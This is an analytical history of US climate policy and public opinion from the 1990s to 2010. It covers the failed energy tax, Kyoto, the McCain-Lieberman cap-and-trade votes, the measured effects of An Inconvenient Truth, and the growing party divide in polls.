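Republicans could not filibuster the tax in the Senate because it was in a reconciliation bill, but it still failed there. Democrats had an 11 to 9 majority on the Finance Committee, so one defector could deadlock it, and David Boren, a Democrat from the oil state of Oklahoma, refused to support the tax. The committee replaced it with a smaller tax on motor fuel. This complicates the argument that the 60-vote rule stopped climate laws, because the tax needed only a simple majority and Democrats still could not assemble one.

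House Democrats had cast an unpopular vote for a tax that never became law. They lost their majority in 1994, for many reasons besides this one, and some later described the experience as being "BTU'd".

In October 1993 the administration released a climate plan that contained only voluntary measures. The coalition told the manufacturers' association that it had played "a pivotal role" in this. It may have, but the administration had just failed to get an energy tax through a Congress its own party controlled, so it had little reason to propose mandatory limits.

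### Byrd-Hagel and Kyoto

Voluntary measures were not reducing emissions, and in 1996 the administration endorsed a binding international agreement. Byrd and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska, responded with a resolution. It advised the president not to sign any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that limited rich countries' emissions without also setting limits for developing countries over the same period. The Senate adopted it 95 to 0 on July 25, 1997.

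The coalition's chief executive, William O'Keefe, said that it met members of Congress every week, and Brulle credits it with helping Byrd and Hagel to round up votes. It is doubtful that they needed much help. The resolution was not binding, and senators who wanted a treaty, such as John Kerry of Massachusetts, voted for it too. They could treat it as an instruction to bargain harder with China and India. So the vote shows that nobody in the Senate wanted to defend an agreement without those countries, and much less about how many senators opposed any limit at all. (Scholars still disagree about how far free riding explains it.)

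In September the coalition and several trade associations launched a $13 million advertising campaign with the theme "It's not global and it won't work". That was more than the coalition's recorded spending during its entire existence.

American negotiators agreed to the Kyoto Protocol that December. It required the United States to cut its average emissions for 2008 through 2012 to 7 percent below their 1990 level. It set no limits for developing countries, so it failed the first of Byrd and Hagel's conditions. Ratification takes two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all are present. At talks in Buenos Aires in 1998, the administration tried and failed to bring developing countries in through emissions trading. It signed the protocol that November but never sent it to the Senate.

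The coalition then had trouble raising money. One of its officials told Brulle that "the appetite just wasn't there" for another campaign, because most members thought the Byrd-Hagel vote and a Republican Senate had already settled the matter. Companies had other reasons to leave, including shareholder resolutions and bad publicity. Nine corporations left between 1996 and 2000, five of them oil companies, and Ford quit in 1999. In 2000 the coalition reorganized to include only trade associations, and it announced its end in January 2002.

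By then George W. Bush had rejected the protocol. State Department notes for officials meeting the coalition in June 2001 included the line that the president had done so "in part, based on input from you". Diplomats' notes for friendly meetings tend to flatter the guests, and Bush had an easier justification in the 95 to 0 vote, which he cited that March when he explained to Hagel and other senators why he opposed the protocol.

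### The McCain-Lieberman bills

John McCain became interested in climate change during his 2000 presidential campaign, when people at town meetings in New Hampshire kept asking him about it. In January 2003 he and Joseph Lieberman, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced the first cap-and-trade bill for greenhouse gases to reach a vote in the full Senate. It covered power plants, factories, large commercial sources and transport fuel. Starting in 2010, it would have capped their emissions at the 2000 level, a much weaker target than Kyoto's. To win votes, the sponsors dropped a planned second stage that would have returned emissions to 1990 levels by 2016.

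The Bush administration, the coal industry and most utilities opposed the bill. Its leading opponent in the Senate was James Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican who chaired the Environment and Public Works Committee. In a floor speech that July he asked whether man-made global warming was "the greatest hoax ever perpetrated on the American people", and he cited the work of Lindzen and other dissenting scientists whom the coalition and the think tanks had promoted. In this case, at least, the skeptics' arguments reached the Senate, although a senator from an oil state might have voted the same way without them.

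The bill failed on October 30, 2003, by 43 to 55. Six Republicans voted for it, and about ten Democrats voted against it, most of them from states that depended on coal, oil, cars or farming. It was the first vote on a national cap, and the bill got more support than many people had expected.

McCain and Lieberman tried again on June 22, 2005, with an amendment to an energy bill, and lost 38 to 60. The amendment kept essentially the same cap as the 2003 bill but added public money for low-emission technology, including new nuclear reactors, in the hope of attracting Republicans. Republican support did not grow, and several Democrats who had voted for the 2003 bill would not vote for nuclear subsidies, which some environmental groups also opposed. Republicans had also gained four Senate seats in the 2004 elections, and the gap between the parties on environmental votes was widening.

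The drop of five votes is therefore poor evidence that senators had become less concerned about warming. On the same day, the Senate voted 53 to 44 to keep alive a resolution from Jeff Bingaman, a New Mexico Democrat, in favor of mandatory, market-based limits on greenhouse gases. About fifteen senators evidently liked the idea of a limit but not the only one proposed. The resolution was not binding, and its conditions were similar to Byrd and Hagel's. The limits should not significantly harm the economy, and they should encourage other countries to do as much.

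### The law in 2005

Congress had passed some climate legislation in these sixteen years. A 1990 act set up a federal research program and required regular assessments of how climate change would affect the country. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, sued twice to suppress the first assessment. The 1992 treaty committed the United States to a goal without a deadline, and an energy law of the same year let companies report their emissions voluntarily. The energy bill that Bush signed in August 2005 included tax breaks and loan guarantees for cleaner technology and nuclear power. No federal law limited carbon dioxide or put a price on it, and the country's emissions from fossil fuels were nearly a fifth higher than in 1990.

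## An Inconvenient Truth and the rise in public concern, 2006 to 2007

Al Gore had been giving a slide show about global warming for years before he lost the 2000 presidential election, and afterwards he took it from city to city. Davis Guggenheim directed a film based on it, *An Inconvenient Truth*, which premiered at the Sundance Film Festival in January 2006, opened in New York and Los Angeles on May 24 and went into theaters nationwide on June 2. It took in about $12 million in June, $8 million in July and $24 million in total in the United States. *The Al Gore Effect* (Jacobsen, 2011) ranks it as the fourth highest-grossing documentary up to then. In May, Rodale published Gore's companion book of the same name, which included many of the slides and topped The New York Times' paperback nonfiction list that summer.

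### What Gore told the audience

Most of the film shows Gore on a stage presenting charts. He explains that carbon dioxide traps heat, and shows how much its concentration in the air has risen since direct measurements began in 1958. A longer chart, based on air trapped in Antarctic ice, shows carbon dioxide and temperature rising and falling together over 650,000 years. Gore climbs onto a mechanical lift to point to the carbon dioxide level projected for fifty years later, far above anything in the record. He illustrates the consequences of warming with photographs of shrinking glaciers and of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, and with maps of Florida and Manhattan partly under water. Between parts of the presentation, he talks about his son's near-fatal accident and his sister's death from lung cancer, after which their father stopped growing tobacco.

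Gore also repeats Gelbspan's complaint about the press. He cites a survey of 928 scientific articles, none of which disputed that people were warming the planet, and another survey that found doubt about the cause in just over half of the newspaper articles it sampled.

Gore spends much less time on remedies. Jacobsen describes the ending as a general call to action, with specific suggestions appearing only in the credits. Those he lists are small, such as changing a light, driving less, recycling more, checking your tires and using less hot water. Flannery had closed his book with a similar checklist. The credits also contained some political requests, such as writing to Congress and insisting that the country freeze its emissions. They named no bill, although the Senate had voted on McCain and Lieberman's cap eleven months before the film opened. In a speech at New York University that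 September, Gore proposed taxing pollution, mainly carbon dioxide, and abolishing payroll taxes in exchange, much as he had in 1992. People who had only seen the film would have learned that emissions had to fall, but not that Gore favored this policy.

*An Inconvenient Truth* won Academy Awards for best documentary and best original song in February 2007. That October, Gore shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The Nobel committee credited him with doing more than any other individual to spread understanding of the measures the world needed to adopt, although the film covered those measures in less depth than its other subjects.

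### How accurate it was

Most scientists who saw the film thought well of it. In an article for The Conversation on the film's tenth anniversary, the climate communication researcher John Cook cited a survey of members of two American scientific societies, one for meteorology and one for geophysics. Of those who had seen and rated the film, 72 percent called it somewhat or very reliable. Only 12 percent of those who had read *State of Fear*, Michael Crichton's novel attacking climate science, said the same of it. Scientists chose whether to see the film, so the 72 percent may be slightly higher than if all the members had seen it. The academic journal GeoJournal asked four scientists, two of whom dissented from the mainstream view, to criticize the film in detail. Gerald North, a Texan climatologist, summed up the exercise and concluded that Gore had made some mistakes but had on the whole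 represented mainstream science.

A court in London reached a similar view. The British government planned to send the film to every secondary school in England, and a school governor from Kent sued because English law forbids schools to promote partisan political views. On October 10, 2007, two days before the Nobel announcement, Justice Michael Burton ruled that schools could show the film if teachers had guidance notes on its disputed claims. He found that the film rested substantially on scientific research and fact, but he listed nine points on which Gore had gone beyond the scientific consensus. For instance, Gore had implied that the sea might soon rise by 20 feet, when scientists expected a rise that large to take millennia. He had also presented Katrina and the melting snows of Kilimanjaro as effects of warming, links that scientists could not establish.

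As Burton said, none of the nine points undermines the film's main argument. But all nine made the danger look nearer or more certain than the evidence allowed, which made the film easy for Gore's opponents to attack.

### Awareness, worry and rank

Gallup (2007) found in March that 41 percent of Americans worried "a great deal" about global warming, up from 26 percent in 2004. This was the highest figure in the series, but only one point above the 40 percent recorded in 2000. *An Inconvenient Truth* may have contributed to the rise, and Gallup later mentioned the film's release when explaining it.

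The dates make it difficult to credit *An Inconvenient Truth* with the rise. Gallup measured great worry about global warming at 36 percent in the middle of March 2006, ten weeks before the film opened, so ten points of the fifteen-point rise came before the film. Gallup also called the 2004 reading abnormally low, so measuring from that year makes the rise look larger. Other environmental worries were also low in 2004 and then recovered. Great worry about the ozone layer, for example, rose by seven points between 2004 and 2006.

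At most, the film accounts for the five-point rise in concern about warming between March 2006 and March 2007. Two polls of about a thousand people each can differ by about four points by chance, so the rise is probably real but only just outside the margin of error. Over the same year, worry about the extinction of plants and animals rose by five points and worry about polluted drinking water by four, so some of the increase in concern about warming looks like part of a general increase in concern about the environment. Gore may have contributed to that general increase too, but this would be hard to show.

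The figure fell every year from 2008 to 2011. Gallup found 37 percent in 2008 (*Little Increase in Americans' Global Warming Worries*), 34 percent in 2009 (*Increased Number Think Global Warming Exaggerated*), 28 percent in 2010 (reported by Van Ryan 2010 in *Poll*, a post for the American Petroleum Institute) and 25 percent in 2011 (reported by Solomon 2011 in *Global warming ranks dead last, says Gallup*). The table compares these figures with the answers to three other questions, which Jones and Saad (2011) give in full in *Gallup Poll Social Series*.

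| March of | Worry "a great deal" | Say the effects have already begun | Say they understand the issue very or fairly well | Say the news exaggerates it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 26% | 51% | 68% | 38% |
| 2006 | 36% | 58% | 74% | 30% |
| 2007 | 41% | 59% | 76% | 33% |
| 2008 | 37% | 61% | 80% | 35% |
| 2009 | 34% | 53% | – | 41% |
| 2010 | 28% | 50% | 82% | 48% |
| 2011 | 25% | 49% | 80% | 43% |

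Awareness rose and stayed higher, with about four in five Americans saying in 2011 that they understood the issue, compared with two in three in 2004. Worry rose by 15 points, then took four years to fall back to its earlier level. The belief that the effects had already begun followed a similar path about a year later. Gallup's *In U.S., Concerns About Global Warming Stable at Lower Levels* (2011) reasonably concluded that greater awareness and understanding do not necessarily bring greater concern. However, respondents were rating their own understanding, and those who believed warming was a hoax may also have felt they understood it very well.

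The salience of global warming hardly changed. In March 2006 it ranked eighth out of ten environmental problems, ahead of extinction and acid rain, and it was still eighth a year later, after *An Inconvenient Truth* had come out and won two Oscars. In 2009 it ranked last of eight, and it was the only one that people had become significantly less worried about over the past year. Gallup's *Water Issues Worry Americans Most, Global Warming Least* (2011) reported that it ranked last of nine in 2011. By then, environmental problems as a group had also fallen behind jobs as a public concern.

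### What the film did to people who saw it

The polls say little about individuals, and three groups of researchers looked at viewers more directly.

*An inconvenient truth?* (Beattie and colleagues, 2011) reports a British experiment in which participants watched informative and emotional clips from the film. The researchers measured mood and five attitudes, including motivation to act and fatalism. The clips made people less happy and less calm, but people also felt more motivated and more able to do something about climate change, and were less likely to think they had no control over it. The researchers were responding to an earlier survey in which better-informed people felt less responsible for warming and less concerned about it. That survey could not establish whether the knowledge or the attitudes came first, which an experiment is better able to do. An experiment also avoids the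 problem that people who choose to see a climate film already care about the climate. However, the researchers picked the strongest clips, and how people feel after a moving clip may be a poor guide to how they will feel in a month.

Nolan (2010), in *"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases*, studied one sample of ordinary moviegoers and one of students. Across the two studies, seeing the film increased people's knowledge of the causes of warming, their concern for the environment and their willingness to cut their own emissions. A month later, viewers in the second study had not necessarily acted on that willingness. Time remarked that people who were already convinced had gone to see Gore and worried more, while everyone else had gone to *Pirates of the Caribbean*. Nolan's results for moviegoers may not apply to people who did not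 go to see the film.

Jacobsen, of the University of Oregon, studied sales of voluntary carbon offsets, which people buy to make up for emissions from their own driving or heating. Carbonfund, a nonprofit seller, gave him records of 12,902 offsets it sold between March 2006 and March 2008, with the buyers' zip codes. The film's distributor gave him the 1,389 zip codes where theaters had shown it. He compared places within ten miles of one of those zip codes with places farther away.

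People near the theaters always bought more offsets, and sales were growing everywhere, so Jacobsen tested whether the gap widened while the film was playing. He estimated that in June and July 2006 sales near the theaters rose by 45 to 63 percent relative to sales elsewhere, depending on the statistical model. The effect seemed to be larger within five miles of a theater than at five to ten miles, and it had almost vanished by October. Sales near the theaters did not dip afterwards, so viewers had probably not just bought offsets earlier than they otherwise would have.

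The method only works if nothing else happened solely near those theaters in the same two months. Jacobsen considers this a modest assumption because the two groups of zip codes followed very similar trends before and after the film. The distributor favored liberal places, so he also checked whether the result depended on them. The effect was, if anything, larger in conservative places, although the difference could have been chance.

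Most of the offsets covered one year, so buyers who stayed convinced should have bought again in the summer of 2007, but Jacobsen found no increase then. Carbonfund did not remind customers that their year was up, and some may have forgotten. The effect was also small. Carbonfund sold 544 offsets near theaters during the two months, and Jacobsen attributes 182 of them, worth about $16,000, to the film. If other sellers did equally well, the film led people to buy about 7,300 offsets nationwide, covering 117,000 tons of carbon dioxide. That equals the annual emissions of 5,500 of the country's more than 100 million households.

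Offset purchases are the closest any of these studies came to measuring willingness to pay, and they are a poor guide to how people would vote on a cap. Very few viewers bought offsets, and the average purchase was a single payment of $103, whereas the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a cap might cost even poor households several times that every year. But a law limits free riding, so people who would not buy offsets on their own might still accept a cap if their neighbors had to pay too.

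### Whether Gore moved the public

Movie tickets cost about $6.50 on average in 2006, so the film sold fewer than four million, enough for less than 2 percent of American adults. Like McKibben's readers, these moviegoers were too few to move a national poll much by themselves. To move polls much, the film had to reach people who didn't see it in theaters, through DVDs, news coverage and conversation.

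The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who believed that human activity was warming the earth rose from 41 to 50 percent between June and July 2006. Jacobsen thinks it plausible that *An Inconvenient Truth* caused at least some of this increase. But nine percent of adults is about 20 million people, and theaters had sold only about three million tickets to the film by the end of July. To cause the whole increase, the film would have had to persuade most of these people through news coverage, within a month. The increase did not last. Pew's figure was 47 percent in April 2008 and 36 percent in October 2009.

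Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, made the most serious attempt to estimate the effect on the whole country. Each pollster asked a different question, and only occasionally, so the results could not be compared directly. The researchers instead measured how the answers to each question changed over time, then estimated the single trend that best fit all these changes, even though the polls covered different periods. The political scientist James Stimson had developed this technique to measure the public's mood on policy in general. Brulle and his colleagues applied it to 74 surveys to estimate public concern in every quarter from 2002 through 2010.

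They then tested five kinds of explanation for the changes in public concern: extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage, cues from politicians, and campaigning by advocates on either side. They measured the prominence of *An Inconvenient Truth* in each quarter by counting its mentions in *The New York Times*, and concern was higher when there were more mentions. Extreme weather had no effect and scientific information very little, while cues from party leaders had the largest effect. In a summary for general readers, *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change*, Brulle and Jenkins (2012) wrote that most advocacy had achieved little, but that the film and Gore's prizes had raised concern "strongly, though briefly".

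That result calls for caution, partly because nine years provide only 36 quarters of data, which is few for separating so many causes. Newspapers also mention a film more often when their readers are already interested in its subject, so public concern may have driven some of the mentions. The events of early 2007 also came close together. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published a major report in February, the same month as the Oscars, and Skocpol notes that it got heavy coverage. She also points out that the index started to climb in mid-2005, well before the film, and peaked in mid-2007. Brulle and Jenkins themselves say that concern was already waning late in 2007, so the Nobel Prize, announced in October, seems unlikely to have added much to it.

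Concern in one quarter tends to resemble concern in the quarter before. The researchers disclose in a note that when they added the previous quarter's level to their model, none of their explanations, including the film, remained statistically significant. They left that level out of the model because, they argue, when the causes of concern change slowly, it absorbs their effects. This is a respectable position among statisticians, but reasonable people could disagree with it, and the finding depends on it.

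Ted Nordhaus and Michael Shellenberger took the opposite view in a 2009 essay carried by Common Dreams. They had founded the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank, and had long criticized the environmental movement's strategy. They argued that Gore had probably had "a good deal more effect upon elite opinion than public opinion", and that Americans' views had barely changed in twenty years, regardless of the economy or the amount of press coverage. About two-thirds believed that warming was happening, and about the same share supported government action, but few felt strongly about it, and almost nobody named it when pollsters asked an open question about the country's most serious problems. Nordhaus and Shellenberger blamed the nature of the threat, which is distant and hard to picture and has no obvious enemy behind it. They also thought that calls to transform the American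 way of life made many people defend it, so louder warnings drove away as many people as they recruited.

Gallup's rankings support their point about salience. They also noticed that some measures had begun to fall before the recession. Pew's figure for belief in warming fell from 79 percent in July 2006 to 71 percent in April 2008, months before the economic collapse. Their claim that opinion was stable is weaker. They wrote that 35 to 40 percent of Americans had worried a great deal over the past twenty years, but nine of Gallup's fifteen readings up to then were below 35 percent, and one was as low as 24. The share also rose from 26 to 41 percent and fell back to 25 within seven years, so it wasn't stable, although it kept returning to about the same level.

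The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Brulle and his colleagues found a short-lived rise in worry, while Nordhaus and Shellenberger looked for a lasting change and did not find one. Nolan and Jacobsen saw the same pattern on a small scale, in people who were moved for a few weeks but had mostly gone back to their habits by the following month or year. If Gore wanted a law, the timing mattered a great deal, because public worry peaked about two years before either chamber voted on a cap that had a chance of passing.

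The other half of the claim, that Gore moved elites, is harder to check, since Nordhaus and Shellenberger offered little evidence for it and there is no annual poll of elites. Cook's experience is a small piece of evidence in its favor. He had hardly thought about climate change before he saw the film, which led him to found Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate skeptics. He says he knows of many other people who took up the subject in the same way. Skocpol writes that the film and the events around it also raised hopes among supporters of cap and trade that they could break the Republican blockade in the Senate. Those hopes lasted longer than the rise in public concern. In March 2009, three months before the House voted, 34 percent of Americans worried a great deal about global warming, about the same as the 35 percent who did in May 1989.

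## How climate opinion divided by party, 1997 to 2010

In 1998, the year after governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol, Gallup asked Americans whether the effects of global warming had already begun. Forty-six percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans said yes, as Guber (2013) reports in *A Cooling Climate for Change*. In March 2010, 70 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans said yes. The national average showed little of this change. It was 54 percent in 2001 and 50 percent in 2010.

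### Sorting and polarization

Partisan sorting can happen without polarization, in which views move further apart. Suppose 200 people rate the danger of global warming from 0 to 10. Half answer 4 and half answer 6, and each party is evenly split between the two answers. If everyone who answered 6 ends up a Democrat and everyone who answered 4 ends up a Republican, opinion has sorted completely, although the parties are only two points apart. If the Democrats then move to 9 and the Republicans to 1, opinion has also polarized.

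Gallup's question measures how many people are on each side, not how far apart they are, so it is good evidence of sorting but weak evidence of polarization. In *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views*, McCright and Dunlap (2011) analyzed ten years of these polls and measured polarization as a growing link between people's views and their party, which is sorting.

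Sorting can widen the gap between the parties without changing anyone's views, as when a Republican who believes in global warming starts calling herself an independent. Sorting may explain some of the change, since Gallup interviewed new people every year and did not follow individuals. It cannot explain all of it, because the national figure fell from 61 percent in 2008 to 50 percent in 2010, and people changing only their party would not have affected the total.

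### Congress

Politicians divided long before voters did. Each year the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, picks the most important environmental votes in Congress and scores members by how often they voted its way. Skocpol averaged the scores for each party across both chambers. The gap between the party averages was 24 points in 1970, 13.5 in 1980, 29 in 1990, 63.5 in 2000 and 73.5 in 2010.

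The average Republican score from the League of Conservation Voters last exceeded 30 percent in 1990, and soon it was mostly below 20. Democratic scores rose more gradually, and members from coal and oil states often broke with their party when a bill threatened local industry. The League chooses which votes to count, and from the 1990s it included more votes on climate and fuel efficiency. This may account for part of the widening gap between the parties, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, since the gap more than doubled in ten years.

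Republicans in Congress opposed environmental measures more than their voters did. From 1973 to 2006, pollsters regularly asked whether the country spent too little on protecting the environment. From the mid-1990s on, Democrats and Republicans differed by 10 to 15 points on this question, a much smaller gap than the one in Congress. Between 2002 and 2006, supporters of both parties became more favorable to environmental spending, while Republicans in Congress voted against the League of Conservation Voters' position nearly 90 percent of the time. Theda Skocpol attributes these votes to pressure from business lobbies, anti-tax groups and the conservative think tanks that were promoting doubt about the science.

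### The public

Jon Krosnick and his colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the debate over Kyoto in late 1997. Guber notes that overall opinion hardly changed, but the researchers saw the parties beginning to split beneath an "apparently calm surface". People were taking cues from leaders they trusted, especially those who knew least about warming.

The table gives the share of each party who told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. The 1998 figures are Guber's and the rest are McCright and Dunlap's, who counted independents leaning towards a party as members of it. The gaps are calculated from unrounded figures.

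| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 46% | 47% | –1 |
| 2001 | 60% | 49% | 11 |
| 2003 | 60% | 42% | 18 |
| 2005 | 64% | 41% | 22 |
| 2006 | 70% | 45% | 25 |
| 2007 | 70% | 46% | 24 |
| 2008 | 76% | 42% | 33 |
| 2009 | 68% | 32% | 36 |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 |

Each poll included only about 400 people per party, so a change of a few points from one year to the next could be chance, but the gap grew far too much over the decade for chance to explain. McCright and Dunlap also found that the growth persisted after they controlled for age, sex, race, income, religion and education, and that it appeared in what people believed caused warming, how worried they were and how threatened they felt.

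The gap between the parties widened in two stages. From 1998 to 2007, the share of Democrats who believed warming had begun rose by 24 points while the share of Republicans hardly changed overall, so Republican denial explains little of the widening in those years. From 2007 to 2010, the Republican share fell by 17 points and the Democratic share ended where it started.

In March 2001, a narrow majority of Republicans (52 percent) attributed rising temperatures to pollution from human activities, as did 59 percent of independents and 72 percent of Democrats, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S*. By 2010 the national figure had fallen from 61 percent to 50. The Pew Research Center found that the share who thought there was solid evidence of warming also fell, from 77 percent to 59, and Guber says that Republicans accounted for most of that decline.

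Guber used Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 to examine how unusual the partisan split on climate was. She found that by 2010 Democrats and Republicans also differed over air pollution and the loss of tropical rainforests. Americans were more divided by party on the environment than on any of nearly a dozen other subjects she compared, including health care, terrorism and illegal immigration. In 1980, researchers who reviewed earlier polls had concluded that party was "not a crucial variable" in explaining the public's environmental concern.

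### Education and the two parties

McCright and Dunlap found that college graduates were more likely than other Americans to think that warming had begun, but mainly among Democrats. Among Democrats, 79 percent of graduates thought so, compared with 59 percent of those without a degree. Among Republicans the figures were 45 and 40 percent. The gap between the parties was therefore 34 points among graduates and 19 points among people without degrees. McKibben had expected people to act once they learned the facts, which implies that better-educated Americans of both parties should have been more likely to accept that warming had begun.

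The contrast between the parties is more striking for self-rated understanding. Democrats who said they understood global warming very well were 17 points more likely than other Democrats to think it had begun, while Republicans who said so were 8 points less likely than other Republicans. These are self-assessments, so they do not show that education made Republicans more skeptical. Republican graduates were slightly more likely than other Republicans to accept warming, though the difference was much smaller than among Democrats.

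McCright and Dunlap attribute the divide to where people got their information. Liberals heard about warming from National Public Radio and Al Gore, and conservatives from Fox News and James Inhofe, so attentive people on each side learned different things. Guber's results fit this explanation, because she found that opinion divided by party only among people who had learned enough to recognize their party's position. The explanation seems at odds with Krosnick's finding that the least informed people followed cues most in 1997. Perhaps people without a view of their own are the easiest to sway during a brief debate, while attentive people absorb more of their party's position over ten years.

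### Party cues

*Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) describes elite cues as convenient but often unreliable. Several researchers have tried to measure how much of the change in opinion came from these cues.

*Shifting public opinion on climate change*, by Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, combined 74 surveys into a quarterly index of public concern. It measured political cues by counting congressional press releases and hearings on climate and recording members' votes on climate bills. The two strongest influences were statements by Democrats in Congress, which raised concern, and votes by Republicans, which lowered it, according to The Journalist's Resource. Economic conditions came close behind. Media coverage also mattered, but it depended largely on politicians' actions and the economy.

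The model accounts for nearly 80 percent of the variation in concern, but with so few quarters of data, this is weaker evidence than it seems. The index does not separate Democrats from Republicans, so it can help explain why the country as a whole became more or less worried, but not why the parties moved apart.

Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, looked at the parties separately. They combined nearly 200 polls into quarterly measures of climate skepticism from 2001 to 2014 and annual measures from 1986, and used software to track party cues in news coverage. Skepticism followed cues from party leaders, especially Democrats, even among Republican voters. Big Think reports that Democratic cues increased before Republican skepticism did, while changes in skepticism did not predict later cues. This makes it less likely that politicians were just responding to voters.

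Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment with 3,000 people recruited online, who read a statement about the scientific consensus along with a cue from a Republican or a Democrat. The experiment further supported the idea that people react against the other party's leaders. They call this a backlash against an "out-group", a group that someone does not belong to and may dislike.

Democratic politicians therefore raised concern in one study and skepticism in the other. Both findings could be true, because a statement by a Democratic senator could worry Democrats and annoy Republicans at the same time, and a national index would record only the net effect. The studies also measured different things, and people can doubt the science and still tell a pollster that they worry a little.

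Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, tested whether conservatives' doubts about climate science came from their leaders by comparing them with doubts about evolution. Scientists agree about both subjects, and many conservatives reject both, but politicians and commentators argued about climate far more. If the climate doubts came from leaders, conservatives who followed the news closely should be more likely than other conservatives to doubt climate science, but no more likely to doubt evolution. Tesler found this pattern. He also found that in the 1990s politically attentive conservatives were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about warming, which would be surprising if conservative values alone had produced the doubt.

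The timing is a weakness in the cue theory, because Republicans in Congress turned against environmental bills in the early and mid-1990s but the decisive fall among Republican voters came after 2007. One plausible explanation is that few voters had heard the cue earlier. Climate came up only briefly in the 2000 presidential campaign, and McCright and Dunlap note that media attention to it after 2004 far exceeded the previous peak in 1997.

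Skytte (2025), in *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, tested party cues as they appear in ordinary news and found that most people barely changed their views on policy. Any single cue may therefore have little effect. Repeated cues over several years may have a larger effect than an experiment can detect, but the experiments did not test this.

### Fox News

Frederick Mayer, a political scientist whose work Skocpol summarizes, classified television stories about climate by their plots. In "Climate Tragedy" stories, scientists warn of a disaster, as they do in Gore's film. In "Hoax" stories, scientists push false claims for political ends. In "Don't Kill the Goose" stories, regulation wrecks the economy. "He Said, She Said" stories present the science as an open dispute, "Policy Game" stories follow the contest in Washington, and "Denialist Conspiracy" stories expose the corporate money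 behind the doubters.

Fox broadcast fewer than a dozen climate stories a year from 2002 to 2004, then 37 in 2005, 39 in 2006 and 190 in 2007. Mayer read day by day through the transcripts for February 2007, the month of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's report and Gore's Oscars. On February 2 Fox reported the panel's findings straightforwardly, and Mayer found no similar report afterwards. Later that evening it featured scientists who thought the report's summary distorted the research for political reasons. Five days later a guest from the Competitive Enterprise Institute called Gore "a member of the intolerant left".

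Skocpol concludes that Fox deliberately encouraged denial when many Republicans might have been persuaded. She notes that Republican doubt, measured by Pew's question about solid evidence and Gallup's about exaggeration in the news, rose sharply between 2006 and 2008, before the worst of the recession. Mayer's transcripts are good evidence of what Fox broadcast but much weaker evidence of its effect, because they cannot show whether Fox changed viewers' minds or told them what they already believed. Skocpol's own measure is also broad, because she counts every plot except Climate Tragedy as either a hoax story or a controversy. A report exposing corporate funding of skeptics therefore counts the same way as a report calling warming a fraud.

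McCright and Dunlap's figures for ideology do not fit her account well. The share of conservatives who thought that warming had begun rose from 44 percent in March 2006 to 50 percent in March 2008, a period that includes the whole year in which Fox ran 190 stories. It fell to 34 percent over the next year, although all the television networks ran fewer climate stories in 2008. The party gap had already reached 22 points by 2005, when Fox hardly covered the subject. Fox's earlier coverage may have contributed to the later fall, or it may have had more effect on beliefs about exaggeration and evidence. An econometric study co-written by Magnus found that social pressure shaped American opinion on climate much more than the media did.

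### The recession

Two studies support an economic explanation for the decline in belief in global warming. In a 2010 working paper on environmental concern and the business cycle, Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen found that when a state's unemployment rose, people there searched Google less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment", and became less likely to tell pollsters that warming was happening. In 2012, Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal compared decades of American polls with European ones. They argued that belief fell too suddenly after 2008 for party politics or media bias to explain, and that opinion would recover when employment did.

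Losing a job can affect someone's view of climate change. People who want the government to concentrate on the economy have a reason to hope that warming can wait, and a problem is easier to put off if they doubt it is real.

A recession affects people of both parties, so it should have lowered the figures for both. To some extent it did. Between March 2008 and March 2009, belief that warming had begun fell by 8 points among Democrats and 11 among Republicans. Over the same period, it fell by 16 points among conservatives and did not change among liberals. The recession therefore looks like a reasonable explanation for part of the national decline but a poor one for the divide. The later recovery in concern was also partisan. According to Gallup, the share of people who worry a great deal about global warming has averaged 20 points higher among Democrats and 16 points higher among independents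 since 2017 than it did from 2009 to 2016, while the Republican average has fallen from 15 percent to 11.

### The hacked emails

In November 2009, weeks before a United Nations climate summit in Copenhagen, hackers released private emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia in England. Skeptics presented the emails as proof that researchers had manipulated data and tried to silence critics. Several official inquiries cleared the scientists of dishonesty, but one in Britain criticized them for being unwilling to share data.

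The emails were released in November 2009, too late to explain most of the change. Gallup had already measured a gap of 36 points between the parties that March, and Pew's figure for belief in human-caused warming had fallen to 36 percent by October. The Republican figure in Gallup's poll fell by only 3 points between March 2009 and March 2010, which is within the margin of error.

The emails may have had more effect on answers to other poll questions. The share of Americans who thought the news exaggerated global warming rose by 7 points that year, and the share who worried a great deal about it fell by 6 points. But the same period included the failure to agree on binding emissions limits in Copenhagen, the fight over health care and high unemployment, and one poll a year isn't enough to separate the effect of the emails from the effects of these events.

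### Gore as the messenger

During the snowstorms of February 2010, Inhofe encouraged his grandchildren to build an igloo on Capitol Hill and named it "Al Gore's new home". Senator Jim DeMint, a Republican from South Carolina, posted that it would keep snowing until Gore gave in. Opponents had associated climate change with one Democratic politician, and some observers think Gore made this easy by becoming the issue's best-known advocate.

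The Breakthrough Institute, whose founders had long doubted that Gore could move the public, has published the fullest version of this argument. Merkley and Stecula contend in its *Debate* that there is little evidence that the industry's misinformation campaign meaningfully reached the public directly. A related essay from the institute argues that Republicans heard overwhelmingly from people who accepted the science, but that these were Democrats and liberals, whom Republicans were inclined to reject. Guber is more tentative, finding it "tempting to suggest" that Gore and other activists emboldened their opponents and politicized the issue. Her polls are ten years apart, so they cannot separate the effect of a 2006 film from the effects of other events between 2000 and 2010.

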